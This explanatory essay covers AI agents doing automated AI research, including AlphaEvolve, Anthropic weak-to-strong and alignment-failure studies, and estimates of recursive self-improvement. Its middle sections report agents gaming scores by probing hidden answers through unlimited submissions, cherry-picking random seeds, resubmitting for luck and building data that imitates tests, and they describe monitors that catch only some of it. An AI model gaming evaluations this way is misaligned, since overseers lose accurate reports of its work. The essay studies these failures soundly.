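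By Amdahl's law, these two figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time, so even making it instant would have shortened training by about 5%. But a 1% saving is worth a lot when training is so expensive, and the search took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

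Google began selling AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, report that it has cut one kind of wasteful rewriting in a Google database by 20%. Klarna used it on one of its largest machine-learning pipelines, where it tried nearly 6,000 programs over three weeks and doubled the pipeline's data processing speed. These examples come from the seller and leave out customers for whom it found nothing. The post gives no newer figure for Gemini's training time.

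The score can also need checking. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) used the loop to lower the best known upper limit on how quickly the work of multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) grows with their size. Each candidate program ran for about five hours and produced a limit. Computers normally round numbers as they calculate, so a limit could have been slightly too low, and the researchers recalculated the final result with exact fractions.

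### Can a weak model supervise a stronger one?

If AI becomes more capable than people, people will have to supervise systems that know more than they do. Researchers study this problem by having a weak model supervise a stronger one. The weak model labels some examples, often wrongly, and researchers look for ways to train the strong model on those labels without teaching it the mistakes.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to a team of agents in a study that Anthropic published in April 2026. Their score has a floor, which is how well the weak model does by itself, and a ceiling, which is how well the strong model does after training on correct labels. The score is the share of the gap between them that a method recovers:

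gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of the answers right and the strong model, trained on correct labels, gets 90%. A method that recovers 23% of the gap brings the strong model to 66.9%, and one that recovers 97% brings it to 89.1%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best one recovered 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 97% within five days. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000. Each had its own workspace, but they shared their findings and code.

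The comparison is uneven because the two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents also had about ten times as many hours, if the researchers worked 40-hour weeks. At $150 an hour, 80 hours of the researchers' time would have cost $12,000, so the agents were not cheaper overall, though they achieved far more.

Besides choosing the problem and the score, the researchers gave each agent a different, loosely worded research direction in the more successful set of runs. When the agents chose their own directions, they soon converged on a few approaches and did worse. But in early trials, requiring a fixed sequence of steps made the agents less effective. They did better when they could run a small experiment first and drop an idea before putting much work into it.

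The researchers then tried two of the agents' methods on new kinds of data. The best one worked on both mathematics and coding. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding, because it relied on a skill the strong model lacked in coding. They also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, where it gained half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues suspect the gain was small because they asked the model for its preferences in too simple a way, but they also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents worked with.

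### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- On the mathematics data, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often the right one.
- On the coding data, they ran the programs to see which ones worked, so they needed neither model's judgement.
- They trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the luckiest.
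- They worked out some of the hidden answers. The evaluation system accepted unlimited submissions, so an agent could change one prediction, submit again and see whether the score rose.

Nobody on the team had predicted any of these tricks, and when the researchers blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours of work. At looser limits, the agents used their submissions more carefully.

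The 97% figure is probably somewhat too high, because the agents could submit to the same test as often as they liked. The successful trials on mathematics and coding are better evidence that the leading method learned something real.

### Ten alignment failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*) used a similar loop on ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models. The score is harder to define for this work than for coding, because correct code is fairly easy to recognise but no single test can establish that a model is honest.

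For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it. A monitor checked the code, and the agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate evaluator scored the result, which the agent shared with the others.

Chen and colleagues used three to five tests for each failure. On each test, they measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closed. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which falls further than an ordinary average when a method does badly on one test. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three tests, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. If it makes no progress on the third test, the geometric mean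 is zero. A method also failed if it made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something false under pressure although it has the right answer | 82% |
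| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
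| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer to agree with the user | 26% |

The April study's 97% is relative to what the strong model could reach with good labels, while these figures are relative to a perfect score, which may be out of reach for a model this small.

The methods also helped on models up to 4.7 times larger. For all ten failures, the trained model beat the untrained one on a test the agents never saw. Beating an untrained model is a low bar, but the result makes it unlikely that the agents had merely learned to pass the visible tests. When the agents worked towards only one test, the results did not carry over.

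The monitoring found less cheating than in April. After the runs, a second monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. Most of the agents responsible had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, and some had built training data that imitated a test. One resubmission reached the top three for its failure, but none of the 39 was among the methods the researchers reported. The monitors used the same model as the agents, so they may have missed some kinds of cheating. Chen and colleagues add that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

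A further experiment came closer to AI improving its own successor. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its safety training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version closed 65% of the gap on the ten failures, using a data set of only about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full safety training, closes 72%. But Sonnet 5 was trying to improve results on the same audit that produced both figures, while Anthropic's training presumably has to prevent many problems that the audit doesn't cover.

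### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked for ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each published on at least one of the ten failures. Participants had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then implemented. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after the agents had searched for an average of 6.4 hours.

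The people had one attempt and never saw a score, while the agents could learn from each result. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check on the model's other abilities. A researcher who had seen her method fail that check could have adjusted it and tried again.

The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts, which favours them even if all their methods are equally good. If every method's true score were 60 and random variation typically moved results by 3 points in either direction, the best of 150 would score about 68. For these reasons, the researchers do not treat this as a direct comparison. Anthropic's summary is less cautious and states that on deception, automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. The 20% is probably the average for human ideas, because the paper reports at least 51% for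 the best one.

The difference in cost is clearer. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, so running five agents for 48 hours costs $960, plus the cost of the graphics processors. One researcher at $150 an hour costs $1,200 for eight hours. It makes sense to have agents try many ideas and people examine the best ones, as Chen and colleagues suggest.

Starting an agent from one of the human ideas did not improve its results. Agents in the April study did better with assigned directions, but those directions were vague, while the August agents received specific proposals that they had to implement first. In the April study's early trials, specific ideas written in advance by Claude made the results worse. The August agents also used a stronger model and began with a literature survey, which may have given them enough direction.

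That survey also gave the agents human ideas to work from. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed an approach people had published in 2023. In single trials on sycophancy, removing the survey lowered the result by nearly nine percentage points, while removing internet access made no noticeable difference.

### What a loop needs from its score

A feedback loop can run only as fast as its results arrive. If each result takes 30 minutes, one graphics processor can test 48 ideas in a day. If each takes five hours, as in the work on matrix multiplication, it can test fewer than five. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and each attempt to fix one could take a week to test. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that safety will improve more slowly than ability, because feedback on ability is easier to get.

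The score also has to take little time and compute to get, because most ideas fail. A laboratory can run 150 half-hour experiments on small models, but it can't fully train its largest model 150 times. It has to test ideas on small models and hope that they still work on large ones. The April method did not work when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4.

The score must also be hard to raise without doing the work. A loop is far more likely than a person to find a flaw in the score because it tries many more ideas. Suppose one idea in 100 happens to exploit a flaw. A researcher who tries three ideas has a 3% chance of hitting on one, while a loop that tries 150 has a 78% chance and will then prefer that idea because it scored well. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that the remaining mistakes will be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least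 likely to catch.

Test suites worked well for the Bun port and the C compiler because people had built up many independent checks, which research seldom has. The August study came closest by combining several tests with a hidden one, but it could do this only for failures that somebody had already learned to measure. A loop can't work on a new or very rare failure because there is no test for it.

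### Do the gains compound?

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini and made Gemini's training more efficient, so its improvements feed back into the model it relies on. Many technologies have similar loops. For example, engineers use computers to design better computers. Progress speeds up by itself only if each improvement makes the next one sufficiently easier to find.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses this feedback as a number that works like the reproduction number of an infection. Small improvements grow from one generation of models to the next when the number is above one and fade when it is below one. Progress can still be fast below one if money, chips and staff keep increasing, and it can look ordinary just after the number passes one.

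Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate such a number. They are nine economists, two of them at METR. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI calculates from many tests, and follow the loop in three steps. A better model makes research more productive, more productive research makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms make the next model better. The loop sustains its own acceleration if the product of the three steps is greater than one:

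research gain per index point × return to research × index points per unit of efficiency > 1

The last figure is about 6.5, based on how the index has risen with computing power. One unit of efficiency here means an increase of about 2.7 times. The return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the researchers set it at 1. The remaining figure must then be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must make research at least 15% more productive.

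Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released when Claude Code first appeared. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded. They would have needed to become about nine times as productive to reach the threshold.

At 9% the product is about 0.6, so the loop amplifies progress but doesn't sustain it. If a laboratory permanently increased its research effort by 10%, the better models would add nearly 6% more, then about 3%, and so on. Its algorithms would end up about 23% better, compared with 10% without the loop. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which is worth about a fifteenth of an index point on the same scale.

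### How far to trust the estimate

The 9% is probably too high for the period it covers, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and research needs more than staff time. If the true gain was twofold, the figure would be about 4%. But the 9% is also an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Staff at Anthropic later said they felt about 12 times as productive with its most capable internal model, but converting that into a gain per point requires the model's score on the index.

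The threshold is no more certain than the 9%. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of how fast algorithms improve that range from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold, and their calculation uses threefold. If tenfold is right and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, which the loop would already have passed. If research effort has recently been growing twice as fast as they assume, because laboratories now run so many agents, the threshold rises to about 31%. The calculation is therefore useful for framing the question but does not answer it. In a July note on the research, METR (2026) reported that two of the economists considered the calibration "very loose" and could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

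Several things could also stop an acceleration after it had begun. Some algorithms have limited room for improvement. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast, however good the agents are. If AI sped up only some of the necessary work, the remaining work would limit the overall gain, as Amdahl's law describes. Computing power for experiments could run short, and some new algorithms may help only when models are trained with more computing power.

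Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up AI development most where results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less in the design of new kinds of model. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares agents to orchard robots that help pick the low apples. The speedrun results fit this, because the agents added little once people had taken the easy gains. AI could therefore bring a short burst of progress on a narrow set of skills.

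METR estimates that Anthropic's models have lately been improving nearly twice as fast as before, but this doesn't settle whether the gains are compounding. AI could help a laboratory move twice as fast, and the pace could then level off. If the gains were compounding, the pace would keep rising even after the laboratory stopped adding staff and computing power.

Laboratories could provide better evidence by publishing how much they spend on agents that do research, for which Cunningham and colleagues found no data. They could also randomly assign research teams a newer or an older model. With models five points apart on the index, teams using the newer one should be about twice as productive if the gain is 15% a point, and about 1.5 times as productive if it is 9%. The experiment would first need a measure of a research team's productivity, which would be harder to define than any of the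 scores the agents worked towards.
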